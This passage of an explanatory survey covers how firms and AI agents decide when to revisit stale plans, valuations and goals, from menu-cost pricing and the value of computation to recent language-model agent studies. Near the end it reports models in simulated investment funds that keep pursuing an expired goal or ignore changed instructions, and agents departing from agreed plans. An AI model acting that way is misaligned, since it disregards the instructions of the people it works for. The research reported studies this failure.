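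In the second quarter of 2022, when the average firm's costs rose by 6.2 per cent, 63 per cent of firms changed their prices, compared with an average of 29 per cent in earlier years. When costs fell by 3.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2023, 43 per cent changed them. Gagliardone and colleagues fed the actual costs into two models. The menu-cost model tracked inflation and the frequency of price changes in both calm and turbulent years, while the random-timing model accounted for only about two-thirds of the inflation surge. The paper is preliminary, and its menu-cost model requires menu costs averaging 1.70 per cent of revenue, somewhat above the 1.22 per cent measured at the American manufacturer.

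Before the pandemic, the measured gaps between firms' prices and their best values had a standard deviation of 13 per cent, compared with 9 per cent in the menu-cost model. Mistakes in measuring costs and targets probably account for part of the difference. Still, a firm's price could easily be a tenth away from its best value in an ordinary quarter.

The smooth Belgian curve doesn't by itself rule out sharp triggers. If some firms acted at a gap of 10 per cent, others at 20 and others at 30, the average across firms would still rise gradually. Noise in the measured gaps flattens the curve further, and Gagliardone and colleagues say the true curve must be steeper. Studies of single retailers, and of French petrol stations that all sell the same product, find steeper curves.

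The food prices are better evidence on this point, because Cavallo and colleagues compared each product with itself. A product with its own fixed trigger would always change by the same amount, so its kurtosis would be 1 wherever the trigger was set. The figures above 2 show that the size of the changes varied considerably even for the same product. A sharp trigger could still produce some of that variation if costs jump, since a supplier's new price list can move the gap from well inside the band to well outside it.

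The evidence therefore supports models in which a firm becomes more likely to act as the gap grows, as it would with Woodford's vague signals, varying menu costs or occasional reviews. It counts against models in which a firm watches constantly and acts at a fixed trigger.

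## How has AI research decided when an agent should think again?

An AI agent often has to choose from a short list of options, such as two warehouses, whereas a firm can set its price at any figure. AI researchers designed their best-known rule for when to think again with such short lists in mind.

In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating a calculation as an action, which an agent should take only if it expects to gain more than it loses through the delay. Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* (2001), explain the rule with a chief executive who is about to close some factories and could first spend a week on a simulation. The simulation is worth running only if it might lead to a better policy and the improvement would outweigh the loss from acting a week later.

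In general, an agent has several options and a current favourite. Let u₁ to uₙ stand for the estimates of those options that it will hold once it has finished a calculation. It doesn't know them yet, but it can judge from past calculations how far its estimates tend to move. The *value of computation* is

E[max(u₁, …, uₙ)] − E[u of the current favourite] − cost of the time

where E stands for the average over everything the calculation might reveal. The agent carries out the calculation with the highest value, repeats this while any calculation has a positive value, and then acts. If no result could displace the favourite, the first two terms are equal and the agent should act at once.

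### An error that costs nothing

Suppose the delivery agent remembers its warehouse as worth 100 a week and could switch for free to another site, which it knows is worth exactly 60. If the warehouse is really worth 61, it is still the better site and the company loses nothing. If the warehouse is worth 50, the company loses 10 a week. Underestimating the warehouse does no harm here, because a warehouse worth 150 is still the better site. Under the squared loss with B at 0.02, the gap of 39 between the remembered 100 and the actual 61 would have lost the company about 30 a week.

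The agent can't see its gap, so it has to average the loss over the errors it thinks possible. If those errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20, the true worth is below 60 only 2.3 per cent of the time, by about 7.5 on average, so looking gains about 0.17 a week. If the standard deviation is 40, the worth is below 60 about 16 per cent of the time, by 21 on average, and looking gains 3.3 a week. Doubling the standard deviation makes a look about twenty times as valuable, but would make it only four times as valuable under the squared loss.

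The gain depends heavily on the margin between the two sites.

| Stored worth of the warehouse, against 60 for the other site | Weekly gain from looking, typical error 20 | Weekly gain from looking, typical error 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | 3.3 |
| 70 | 4.0 | 11.5 |
| 60 | 8.0 | 16.0 |

To work out from these gains when the agent should look, suppose that a look costs 3, as before, that the worth moves by 5 a week, and that the company will keep whichever site the agent picks for the next ten weeks. The agent should then look once the gain reaches 0.3 a week, which happens about 19 weeks after the last look with 100 in memory and a little over two weeks after it with 70. Under the squared loss, the agent looked every 3.5 weeks whatever figure it had in memory.

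In an Ss model, the agent knows how far off it is and decides whether correcting the error is worth the revision cost. The size of error that triggers a revision depends on the fourth root of a combination of volatility, stakes and that cost. Russell and Wefald's agent doesn't know what further thinking will reveal, and it decides whether the result could change what it does. It can therefore sensibly keep a badly wrong value estimate for a means that is far ahead of its rivals or far behind them.

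This has an awkward consequence for anyone who reuses the figure. The 19 weeks are right only while the other site is worth 60. If that site improves to 95, the 100 in memory suddenly matters, although the warehouse itself hasn't changed. An agent that scheduled its next look when the margin was 40 would need to reschedule it, so it has to keep track of the alternatives as well as its favourite. (The warehouse figures are an application of the 1991 rule to an invented case, not a result about any deployed agent.)

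### Why the rule needs shortcuts

Applying the rule exactly would take more computing than it saves. A calculation is often useful only because of the calculations that follow it, so its value depends on every sequence the agent might go on to perform. Russell and Wefald simplify the problem by assuming that the agent compares only single steps and values each step as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards.

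That can stop an agent from thinking when it should. Suppose a look at the warehouse has two parts, the delivery records and the forecasts, and either alone could lower the estimate by at most 30. Neither can close a margin of 40, so the shortcut gives each a value of zero and the agent looks at neither. Together, they might have shown that the warehouse was worth 40.

Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, replaced the fixed shortcut with a learned one. They observed that the true value of a calculation lies between the value of taking one more step and the value of learning everything. They then had a program learn a policy built on those bounds. The 0.17 a week for the warehouse is the value of learning everything, since it assumes that a look reveals the exact worth. No partial check could gain more than that, so an agent can rule out many checks without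 analysing them.

### Bold and cautious agents

Other researchers asked how firmly an agent should hold to its plans. Many of them worked with *belief-desire-intention* agents, a design based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human planning. Such an agent has beliefs about the world and desires about how the world should be, and it commits to some of those desires, which become its intentions. It then makes a plan to achieve its intentions and follows it, because it can't weigh every option at every moment.

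*Robots with the Best of Intentions* (Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, 1999) defines an optimal agent as one that reconsiders its intentions exactly when doing so will change them. No agent can follow this standard directly, because it has to reconsider to find out whether its intentions would change. Practical agents therefore need a rule of thumb.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared two extreme rules. A *bold* agent finishes its current plan before reconsidering, while a *cautious* agent reconsiders at every opportunity. They tested both in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette described in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). Holes appear and disappear at random, and the agent scores points by reaching them with tiles before they vanish. An experimenter can set how quickly the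 world changes and how long the agent takes to think.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack reports that those experiments supported commitment. She reran the comparison in a richer Tileworld where the agent also had to refuel and build stockpiles, trying 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs for each combination. The most committed agent scored higher than the least committed one at every rate, though the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates.

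The committed agent's advantage first rose with the rate of change and then fell. Pollack's explanation is that in a slow world, few new options appear, so ignoring them saves little time. As the world speeds up, the uncommitted agent spends more time weighing options while holes disappear. In a very fast world, every agent fails most tasks, so missing a good opportunity does more harm, which offsets some of the time saved. An option that looked important enough could still interrupt the committed agent's plan.

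Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), tested agents on a 20-by-20 grid where making a plan took 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps, during which the world kept changing. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slowly changing worlds, and the cautious agent overtook it at a rate of change of about 28 on a scale of 1 to 80. When planning took four steps, the cautious agent's performance suffered most, because it planned for four steps each time it moved one.

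The result for slow worlds is odd. Schut and Wooldridge appeal to the intuition that an agent should stick to its plan when the world is unlikely to change. That explains why replanning would be unnecessary there, but not why it would do harm when it takes no time. Perhaps a cautious agent that always heads for the nearest hole wastes steps by turning back, but their experiment doesn't test this.

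### An agent that chooses when to reconsider

Schut and Wooldridge's agent avoids both extremes by applying Russell and Wefald's idea to a single calculation, reconsidering its target. Before each step, it compares its distance to the hole it is heading for with a rough guess at how close a new hole might be. The guess is the average distance to a cell on the grid, divided by the number of holes that have probably appeared since the agent last reconsidered. If the current hole is closer than that, the agent keeps going.

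Suppose the average distance is 12 and the agent is 8 steps from its target. When the expected number of new holes is one, the guess is 12 and the agent keeps going. When the expected number reaches two, the guess falls to 6 and the agent reconsiders. If it were only 3 steps away, it would wait until the expected number passed four. The agent doesn't see new holes appear, so it relies on elapsed time, as the agent that looked on a schedule did. But it waits longer when it is close to a reward, because a new hole is then unlikely to change its choice.

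When planning took no time, this adaptive agent beat the other two at every rate of change. When planning was slow, it scored about as well as the bold agent with far fewer moves. Its advantage came partly from information that a deployed agent would seldom have, because Schut and Wooldridge told it how often holes appear and kept that rate constant within each run. The delivery agent that believed σ was 5 when it was 20 shows what can happen without that information.

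One of Schut and Wooldridge's findings seems to contradict the economic models. Their adaptive agent became less committed as the cost of planning rose, whereas in a menu-cost model a higher revision cost widens the band. They explain that more happens in the world while the agent is planning, so the agent does better to replan sooner. However, their published rule for the Tileworld has no term for the cost of planning. Longer planning affects the rule only by raising the expected number of new holes, which makes the agent reconsider earlier. Their general theory does subtract a time cost, and a rule that included it might well have produced the opposite result.

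An agent with a signal about its plan that takes little computation doesn't have to reconsider at fixed intervals. Parsons and colleagues describe a simulated robot, Milou, that fetches potato crisps from two rooms in a food factory. Its navigation software scores the current route between 0 and 1 ten times a second. When Milou found the main door of one room closed, the software switched to a route through a cluttered corridor and the score fell to 0.2. The drop prompted the robot's planning program to reconsider and send Milou to the other room first. Later the same door was still closed and the score dropped again, but this time there was no alternative, so Milou took the corridor. By Parsons and colleagues' standard, the second reconsideration was wasted effort.

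The signal also covered only the chosen route. The score fell when that route got worse but gave the planning program no information about better options elsewhere, such as a shortcut through a newly opened door. A delivery agent that monitors only how full its warehouse is would similarly notice half-empty weeks but not a better site that had become available across town.

### Repair, replan or abandon

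In these experiments, an agent that reconsiders can pick a new target and make a new plan. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, lets it patch the old plan instead. The paper is theoretical and has not been peer reviewed, and Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, a firm that invests in AI. He checked his results numerically but did not fit the model to data.

Suppose a bridge closes while the delivery agent is working through a 30-step plan. It can reroute the affected vans, draw up a new plan for the day, or hand the day over to a human dispatcher. In Tewari's model, the choice depends mainly on the *effective depth* of the damage, which is the share of remaining steps that the agent has to recheck. A broken step affects every later step that relied on it. If each step in a six-step plan depends on the one before, a random broken step forces the agent to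 recheck 3.5 steps on average, including the broken one. If the six steps form two independent chains of three, the average is 2.

As the damage to a plan grows, repairing it takes more work and produces a worse plan. Making a fresh plan takes a fixed amount of work and restores full quality, but it changes most of the steps. Tewari therefore adds a *stability price*, a penalty for each step that differs from the old plan. It is meant to account for the effect on people who approved the old plan and other agents that arranged their work around it. The manufacturer that had to explain its new prices to customers faced a similar burden.

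The best policy is to repair the plan when the depth is below a threshold and otherwise to replan, or to abandon the goal if even a fresh plan isn't worth making. In Tewari's illustrative numbers, the finished plan is worth 40, computing a fresh plan subtracts 3 from the payoff and changes 24 of the 30 steps, and giving up is worth 20. The table gives the resulting threshold.

| Stability price per changed step | Threshold if a fresh plan costs 3 | Threshold if a fresh plan is free |
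|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 48% |
| 0.70 | repairs at any depth | 90% |

If handing the job to the dispatcher were worth 35 instead of 20, the agent would never replan at a stability price of 0.25, because a fresh plan would be worth only 31 after costs. It would repair damage of up to about 41 per cent and hand over anything worse.

### What if planning is free?

The top right entry in the table covers the case where making a new plan takes no effort and nobody minds changes. The agent then replans after every disturbance. From this, Tewari concludes that as language models make planning easier, only a penalty for changing plans will keep agents committed to them, and he advises designers to set that penalty deliberately.

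His appendix weakens the word "only". The main model assumes that a fresh plan always succeeds, but the appendix lets it fail, which gives the agent a good reason to keep a plan that mostly works. Suppose the agent loses nothing by computing, but one fresh plan in ten fails and leaves it with 20, the value of giving up. Replanning then loses it 2 on average. If repairs always work, the agent should still repair damage of up to 24 per cent, even at a stability price of zero.

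Tewari also concedes that a language model may use about as much computing for a small repair as for a large one, and that small damage may not reduce a plan's quality. If small repairs lose no quality, an agent has no reason to discard its plan after minor damage, even if planning takes no computing and there is no penalty for changing plans.

A bigger assumption is that the agent knows how deep the damage is. In the costly-observation model, the agent could overwrite its figure for free but still waited 3.5 weeks because looking cost 3. So an agent that hasn't noticed its plan is broken will keep it, however easy planning is and however low the stability price.

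The stability price is also hard to determine. Tewari treats it as a setting that designers choose, and he doesn't model the people or agents that a change would burden. A high enough stability price can justify almost any degree of commitment, so the theory can't be used to show that an agent is too stubborn unless someone first measures how much its changes burden others.

### Patching a plan again and again

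Tewari's second model covers repeated disruptions. Each one adds to the *mismatch* between plan and world, which lowers the agent's payoff in every period until it revises. If every revision also lowers the payoff by at least some fixed amount, the agent leaves small mismatches alone, so it has an inaction band. Like Dixit's firm, it may knowingly keep a plan it would never choose afresh.

A two-period version gives the width of the band. Suppose revising the plan lowers the agent's payoff by 3 and the mismatch lowers it by m per period. Revising today avoids the loss of m today, and also tomorrow unless another disruption damages the plan first, which happens with probability p. The agent should therefore leave the plan alone while m is below 3/(2 − p). It tolerates a loss of up to 1.5 per period if there is no risk of a new disruption, and up to 2 if the chance is even. More frequent disruptions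 make the agent tolerate a larger mismatch because a repaired plan is less likely to last.

That last result depends on the two-period version's convenient assumption that a new disruption leaves the plan in the same state whether or not the agent has just revised it. In the main model, a disruption adds to whatever mismatch is already there. If the same were true in the two-period version, with small disruptions and a cost proportional to the mismatch, a new disruption would add the same cost whether or not the agent had just revised the plan, and the agent would tolerate 1.5 whatever the value of p. For the main model, Tewari relies on numerical solutions. The band widened with the probability of disruption in 22 of 25 cases, which he presents as an unproved regularity.

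The main model also lets mismatch grow but never shrink between revisions, so Tewari's agent never has reason to wait for its gap to close by itself, which was part of why the warehouse agent with free sight waited. But a closed bridge may reopen, and a service that refuses requests in the morning may accept them in the afternoon. For disruptions like these, the model probably makes the agent revise too soon.

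Repairs also build up what Tewari calls *patch debt*, the amount that repairs since the last fresh plan add to the cost of running the plan. In his illustration, each repair adds 0.09 per period, and replanning costs up to 3.45 more than repairing. A fifth repair would bring the debt to 0.45 per period, so a fresh plan would make up the difference in about eight periods. The band also narrows as the debt grows, so the agent waits less before reconsidering a heavily patched plan.

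If the extra running costs eventually exceed the difference in cost between a repair and a fresh plan, the agent is bound to make a fresh plan at some point. If they level off below that difference, repairing forever can be optimal. Tewari assumes that repairs always add to the debt, but notes that a repair that tidied up the plan could reduce it.

A stored valuation could build up something like patch debt, though this is an inference, since Tewari's model covers only plans. An agent might take 15 off the warehouse's 100 for the ring road, add 20 for a new customer and subtract 5 for higher rent, without ever rerunning the forecasts. Each adjustment is sensible and takes little computation, but the total depends on an old calculation and on the assumption that the adjustments don't affect one another.

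### When to measure the damage

Tewari returns to Russell and Wefald's question when he asks whether measuring the damage before acting is worth the effort. With his illustrative numbers and a stability price of zero, the agent should repair below a threshold of 32 per cent damage and replan above it. If the damage is equally likely to be 10 or 50 per cent deep, measuring it is worth about 1.2, because the agent would repair in one case and replan in the other. If it is either 50 or 90 per cent deep, measuring is worth nothing, since the agent would replan anyway. Always replanning without checking is therefore optimal if disruptions are reliably severe and a fresh plan is better than giving up.

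Tewari checked his results with a separate program that recomputed them from the model's basic assumptions. It evaluated the one-off choice about 1.6 million times and found no violations of the results he had proved. He did not release the program with the paper. Such checks can catch errors in the algebra but can't show that the assumptions describe real agents. On that question, Tewari offers only a qualitative comparison with two sets of published experiments. In one, on a delivery-planning problem, repair changed 8.9 per cent of the original plan's first-step actions and replanning changed 66 per cent. In the other, a benchmark of travel-planning agents, no single strategy was best in every case.

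The calculation for measuring damage begins when the agent knows that something has broken. An agent learns of a cancelled flight or a closed bridge without checking, but not of a warehouse that loses 1 a week in value. For such slow changes, it still needs a schedule for looking, or an easily computed signal like Milou's score, before it can decide whether to repair anything.

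## What do current language-model agents do when a plan or a purpose goes stale?

In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses each action after reading its instructions, a record of what has happened so far and often a plan. The plan is stored text, so it can go out of date just as the delivery agent's 100 did. A temporary goal can also go stale, when the agent has to drop it. Most experiments on such agents test stale plans, and a few test stale goals. None of those below tests a stored number like the 100, so applying their results to cached valuations is an inference.

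### Learning when to plan

*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2026) builds directly on Russell and Wefald's idea that an agent should think only when thinking is worthwhile. It defines the *planning advantage* as the expected reward under a new plan minus the expected reward under the old one. The agent should plan when this advantage outweighs the drawbacks of planning. These include the text the model has to generate, the delay, and instability, which grows when the agent replans often and its plans are poor.

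In theory this is a state-dependent rule, because the advantage depends on how badly the old plan now fits. But the agent never computes the advantage. To do so it would have to write the new plan, and by then it would already have spent the computation. Paglieri and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The reward is the task score minus a penalty for the length of each plan, and the model learns when to start its answer with a plan and when to just act.

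Before training anything, they had Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, plan at fixed intervals (every step, every second step, every fourth and so on) in a survival game called Crafter and in a search through a maze-like graph. In both, some intermediate frequency did clearly better than either planning at every step or never planning.

The square-root formula also gives a best interval for looking on a fixed schedule, but only because each look costs money. Here the games paused while the model planned, and the score ignored the amount of text, so extra planning should have been harmless, but it lowered the score. Paglieri and colleagues attribute this to instability, with the agent doubling back or swinging between subgoals. Such wasted steps may also explain why Schut and Wooldridge's cautious agent did badly in slow worlds.

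A smaller Llama model, trained first on examples that contained plans and then with reinforcement learning, learned to make a plan, follow it and replan when necessary. It reached the game's harder achievements more reliably than a model trained in the same two stages without plans. The learned rule has no explicit threshold, so the only way to find out how stale a plan must be before the agent replaces it is to test the agent.

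### A score for staleness

Other designers specify the threshold explicitly. Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, work with a simulated agent that rescues objects from fire, flood or wind. Many simulators pause while the model thinks, but in theirs the fire keeps burning. With the simulation paused, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rescued 77 per cent of the objects' value in the fire scenes, the best result of ten agents. With the fire still burning, it rescued 10 per cent. Across all the scenes it took about 13 seconds per decision, which left time for only about four actions.

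To save time, Zheng and colleagues have the model list several targets in advance, and the agent works through the list without consulting the model again. A *staleness score* measures change since a snapshot taken at the moment of planning. It is a weighted sum of the time that has passed, how far the agent has moved, how many objects have changed and how far the hazard has spread. When the score reaches a fixed threshold, the agent discards the list and asks for a new one.

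This is close to an Ss rule in which checking the gap takes little computation, since a short calculation replaces a call to the language model. The score also includes something like the stakes, because valuable objects count for more. Suppose each object's weight is 1 plus its value, and the scene contains a handbag worth 5 and three hairbrushes worth 1 each. If the handbag moves, the object part of the score is 6/12, or 0.5. If one hairbrush moves, it is 2/12, or about 0.17.

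The time part makes the rule a hybrid, because the score rises even when nothing the agent can see has changed. This makes sense in a burning house, where the agent can't see every room.

An agent that worked from such a list rescued 40 per cent of the value on average, and 44 per cent when a second model checked its current action in the background. The best agent that consulted a language model for every decision rescued 25 per cent. These results compare whole designs, and the agent with a list also waited 0.4 seconds per decision instead of 2.5, so the figures don't show how much the staleness score contributed or whether the threshold was in the right place.

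### Replanning on surprise

Sometimes a plan goes stale because a partner switches tasks. In the kitchen game Overcooked, two players cook and deliver dishes together. If one switches from chopping to washing up while the other is already heading to the sink, they duplicate each other's work.

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that estimates which job its partner is doing from the partner's visible moves. If the latest moves would be very unlikely for that job, the agent drops what it is doing and asks the language model for a new plan, provided its estimate was stable and confident beforehand and it hasn't interrupted itself recently. This trigger is state-dependent, and monitoring it takes little computing because the estimate comes from a probability calculation, not the language model.

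Goel and colleagues compared it with three other triggers: a clock that fires every ten steps, a rule that fires whenever the partner finishes a job or picks up a relevant item, and a second language model that judges when to replan. Each table cell gives the average reward, then the number of replans per episode, in the most open of their three kitchens.

| Partner prefers | Surprise | Every ten steps | Partner events | Model as judge |
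|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plating and washing | 1533 / 2.0 | 1490 / 43 | 1510 / 169 | 1480 / 119 |
| Chopping and potting | 337 / 1.8 | 515 / 15 | 304 / 50 | 403 / 34 |
| Fetching mushrooms and rice | 1420 / 3.0 | 1395 / 51 | 1370 / 115 | 1400 / 98 |

In the first row, the clock triggered replanning more than twenty times as often as surprise did, for about the same reward. When the target follows a random walk, a clock needs only about three times as many resets as a surprise trigger to be equally accurate. The ratio is probably larger here because a partner keeps one job for a while and then switches, so most scheduled replans happen when nothing has changed.

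In the second row, however, the agent earned about 50% more reward when it replanned by the clock than when it replanned on surprise. Each average comes from only 20 runs, and rewards under the surprise trigger had a standard deviation of 270, so chance may explain part of the difference. Still, an agent that replans twice an episode can miss things that an agent replanning fifteen times would catch.

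In the kitchen experiment, Goel and colleagues also measured how often an agent that had correctly identified its partner's job still chose, or carried on with, a job that didn't fit. In the open kitchen, this happened 41 per cent of the time for ProAgent, an earlier language-model agent without the interruption rule, and 20 per cent of the time for the agent with the rule. The two agents identified the partner's job about equally well (78 and 79 per cent), so they differed mainly in whether they acted on that knowledge.

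Using the estimate as an alarm did more to solve this than putting it in the text the model reads. With partners who preferred plating and washing, the agent earned 1080 with neither, 1190 with the estimate only in its text, 1405 with only the alarm and 1533 with both. But in a ring-shaped kitchen with the mushroom-and-rice partners, the agent with neither earned the most.

### Checking a cache in the background

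*AgenticCache* (Kim, Wu and Tambe, 2026) relies mainly on a clock. It stores which plan usually follows which when agents do household tasks in simulation. In runs with GPT-5, for example, agents that had just grasped an object next planned to put it into a container 59.7 per cent of the time. When an agent finishes one plan, it takes the next from this cache without waiting for the language model.

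Meanwhile, a background process periodically asks the model what it would have done. If the answer matches a plan the agent has adopted since the question went out, the process strengthens the stored transition. If it doesn't, the agent immediately switches to the model's plan. Either way, the process then stops asking until the current plan ends.

The cache is also partly state-dependent. Each transition is stored with the range of circumstances in which the agent has used it, such as the number of objects it was holding. An entry doesn't apply outside its range, and if no entry applies, the agent stops and waits for the model. The range works much like an inaction band, except that its edges come from past experience rather than a calculation of costs.

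Across twelve combinations of task and model, Kim and colleagues report that success rose by 22 per cent on average, while running time fell by 65 per cent and the amount of text processed fell by half. Most of the benefit came from the checking. On a transport task, agents whose cache was never updated succeeded 24 per cent of the time, against 70.7 per cent for the full system. Revising the stored transitions accounted for about 12 points of the difference, and replacing the current plan midway accounted for about 35.

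Kim and colleagues stop the queries after a confirmation because the model and the cache already agree, so another query should reveal nothing. That holds only if nothing changes before the plan ends, but in a shared kitchen another agent may take the pan. When agents started long tasks with an empty cache, GPT-5's success rate fell from 82.2 to 80.6 per cent. Kim and colleagues suspect one cause was stored transitions that still looked plausible after the surroundings had changed.

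The system also shows the trade-off between reconsidering a plan well and doing so quickly. GPT-5-mini is the weaker model, but it answers sooner, so its cache got more corrections early on. For the first few hundred frames, its agents' plans were closer to what GPT-5 would have chosen at that moment than the GPT-5 agents' plans were. The GPT-5 agents later did better on this measure, but they still spent about a quarter of their time on plans that GPT-5 would not have picked at that moment. They nevertheless succeeded 93 per cent of the time, against 90 per cent for agents that asked GPT-5 at every step, so many of the differences can't have mattered much.

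### When something breaks

Without a built-in trigger, the model has to notice that its plan no longer fits. How well it does so depends heavily on whether it gets an explicit signal of the problem. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 400 tasks that required a chain of simulated tools, such as a stock-price lookup followed by a currency conversion, and broke one of the tools along the way. Some faults produced an error message, while others produced a correctly formatted but wrong answer, such as a negative stock count.

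The table shows how often the models recovered, by retrying, finding another route or giving up where no route existed. The prompt included a warning that tools might fail.

| | Fault goes away after one call | Fault is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Plausible but wrong answer | 28% | 18% |

A silent fault is the closer match to a warehouse that loses 1 a week in value, because nothing tells the agent to look. The warning itself made a big difference. For silent faults that went away after one call, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview completed 7 per cent of tasks without the warning and 43 per cent with it, compared with about 70 per cent when nothing broke. Much of the failure was therefore a failure to check, which a model can partly overcome if someone tells it to. (The warning also suggested ways to recover, so not all of the gain came from noticing.)

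The top right cell is the more worrying one for replanning. There the model sees an error message but recovers only 38 per cent of the time, because retrying doesn't help and it has to find another route or stop. Across six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with 17.9 points more success on undisturbed tasks but only 4.9 points more recovery.

A separate checker can detect when a plan is failing. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026), a second call to a language model judges whether an agent on a live website has achieved its current subgoal. If several attempts fail, the agent gets one chance to replan, and it decides whether to continue from the last success or start again. This is another state-dependent trigger. After replanning, the plans were less like those of human experts. Among plans written in a formal planning language, the share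 of human steps with an exact match fell from 68 to 59 per cent. But the agents completed more subgoals and more tasks. A plan that fits what the agent has found on the page can apparently be better for that agent than the expert's, so similarity to a human plan is a poor way to judge a revised one.

The same caution applies to a figure in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), where agents recovered from about 36 per cent of their deviations from the path a human had taken. Agents that had planned the whole task in advance recovered from 31 per cent. Some deviations may have been other ways of doing the job.

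If the agent learns exactly what has broken, it only has to decide how large a response to make. In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cancelled a flight, hotel or attraction in travel plans that a customer had accepted, then compared three methods of revising the plans on 500 cases. For methods that needed a language model, the table shows the results with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

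| Method | Success | Changes per successful repair | Share of the old plan kept | Text processed per case, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the trip afresh with a solver | 97.0% | 6.6 | 65% | 1,369 |
| Repair the affected part by fixed rules | 96.8% | 1.0 | 93% | none |
| Let the model edit the plan | 87.8% | 1.0 | 93% | 23,469 |

The fresh plan and the rule-based repair were equally successful, but the fresh plan changed five or six more bookings than the cancellation required. Tewari's stability price is meant to capture the burden of such extra changes. Tewari also assumes that a small repair takes less work than a fresh plan, but here the language model processed 17 times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) to edit a plan as to help make a new one. For a fresh plan, the model only has to extract the customer's requirements, and a solver does the rest. So the work of revising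 a plan depends at least as much on how the agent makes its plans as on the size of the damage.

When Yuan and colleagues cancelled two or three bookings at once, fresh planning succeeded in 93 per cent of cases, rule-based repair in 89 per cent and editing by the model in 67 per cent. Tewari's theory also favours a fresh plan when the damage is extensive. But Yuan's study used different trips for each combination of cancellations, so the comparison doesn't show how much damage makes a fresh plan better than repair.

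*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted user complaints about AI agents by type. Failure to adapt a plan to changed circumstances accounted for 0.5 per cent of reports (35 in all), compared with 11.5 per cent for departing from the expected course or an agreed plan. The first figure probably understates how often agents follow stale plans. Users see at once when an agent leaves an agreed plan, but an agent that follows an outdated one looks obedient to anyone who hasn't noticed the change either.

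Agents can also depart from their initial plan because it loses influence as the record of their work gets longer, according to *From Plan to Action* (2026). Repeating the plan every five steps made DeepSeek-V3 follow it more closely but made little difference to the other models. None of the economic models includes this kind of fading. A firm's price stays the same until someone changes it, but an agent's plan can lose influence without any decision to drop it. So an agent that leaves its plan may not have noticed any change in the world.

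### Holdings from an old goal

When a goal expires, an agent should also reconsider the actions it took to pursue that goal. If the delivery agent leased the warehouse to prepare for a Christmas rush, it should reconsider the lease in January as well as stop buying Christmas stock. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this in a simulated investment fund. The agent receives a lasting goal, such as keeping the emissions of the companies it owns low, and a temporary one, such as making money until the fund reaches a certain size. By the end of the temporary phase, over 95 per cent of its portfolio is in stocks that suit the temporary goal. It then has to recognise that the phase is over and switch to the lasting goal.

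Arike and colleagues separately score buying the wrong stocks after the switch and failing to sell the old ones. The second score, *drift through inaction*, is the share of the final portfolio still in old-goal stocks, minus the share in a comparison run that had only the lasting goal. An agent that ends with 40 per cent in such stocks, against 5 per cent in the comparison run, scores 0.35. The agent was instructed to sell these stocks, so if it kept them, it was not for lack of an instruction.

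Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024, and all of them drifted further from the lasting goal the longer the temporary phase had been. They found evidence that the models became more prone to copying patterns as the text grew, so a long run of purchases for one goal makes further purchases for that goal more likely. The sunk-cost fallacy is different because it depends on how much the agent has spent, not on how often it has repeated an action.

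Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025 in *Inherited Goal Drift*. Most recognised the end of the temporary phase, and most then stayed close to the right goal. In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, played the first 42 quarters and drifted. A newer model then took over its record and portfolio for ten quarters. Only GPT-5.1 consistently removed all the drift. Most of the others invested each quarter's new money correctly but did not sell the holdings they had inherited.

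Suppose the fund holds 100 in the wrong stocks and receives 5 of new money each quarter. If the agent spends all the new money on the right stocks but sells nothing, 100 of the fund's 150 is still in the wrong stocks after ten quarters. An observer who checked only the purchases would conclude that the agent had fully adopted its new goal.

These agents had noticed the change and worked out what to buy, so their failure was in changing course. Dixit's firm keeps a losing business to protect an option, but these agents had no such reason, because their instructions required them to use the whole budget for the current goal. A simpler explanation is that some agents read "budget" as meaning only the new money. In a related test, Menon and colleagues compared instructions that explicitly included the stocks already held with instructions that didn't. The explicit version almost eliminated the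 failure in GPT-5-mini but made little or no difference for most of the other models, so ambiguity can't fully explain it.

The researchers also changed the goal without announcing it. After a model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, they rewrote the instructions at the top of its text to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. After the change, models nearly always pursued one goal or the other throughout a run, rather than a mix of the two.

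The forgetful delivery agent had to spend resources to look at the warehouse. These models had the new goal in the text they read before every action, but that was evidently not enough. Menon and colleagues can't say whether the models missed the change or gave more weight to their own record. When they moved the test to a hospital's emergency queue, they also found that the effect of an inherited record depended strongly on the setting. Models released since then may do better, as GPT-5.1 already did.

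### Money already spent

In the study of organisations, *escalation of commitment* means that people responsible for a failing investment keep putting money into it. The idea is closely related to sunk costs in economics. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), which studies this tendency in language models, lists explanations that researchers have proposed for it in people, including the money already spent, the feeling that the project is nearly finished, and personal accountability for the original choice.

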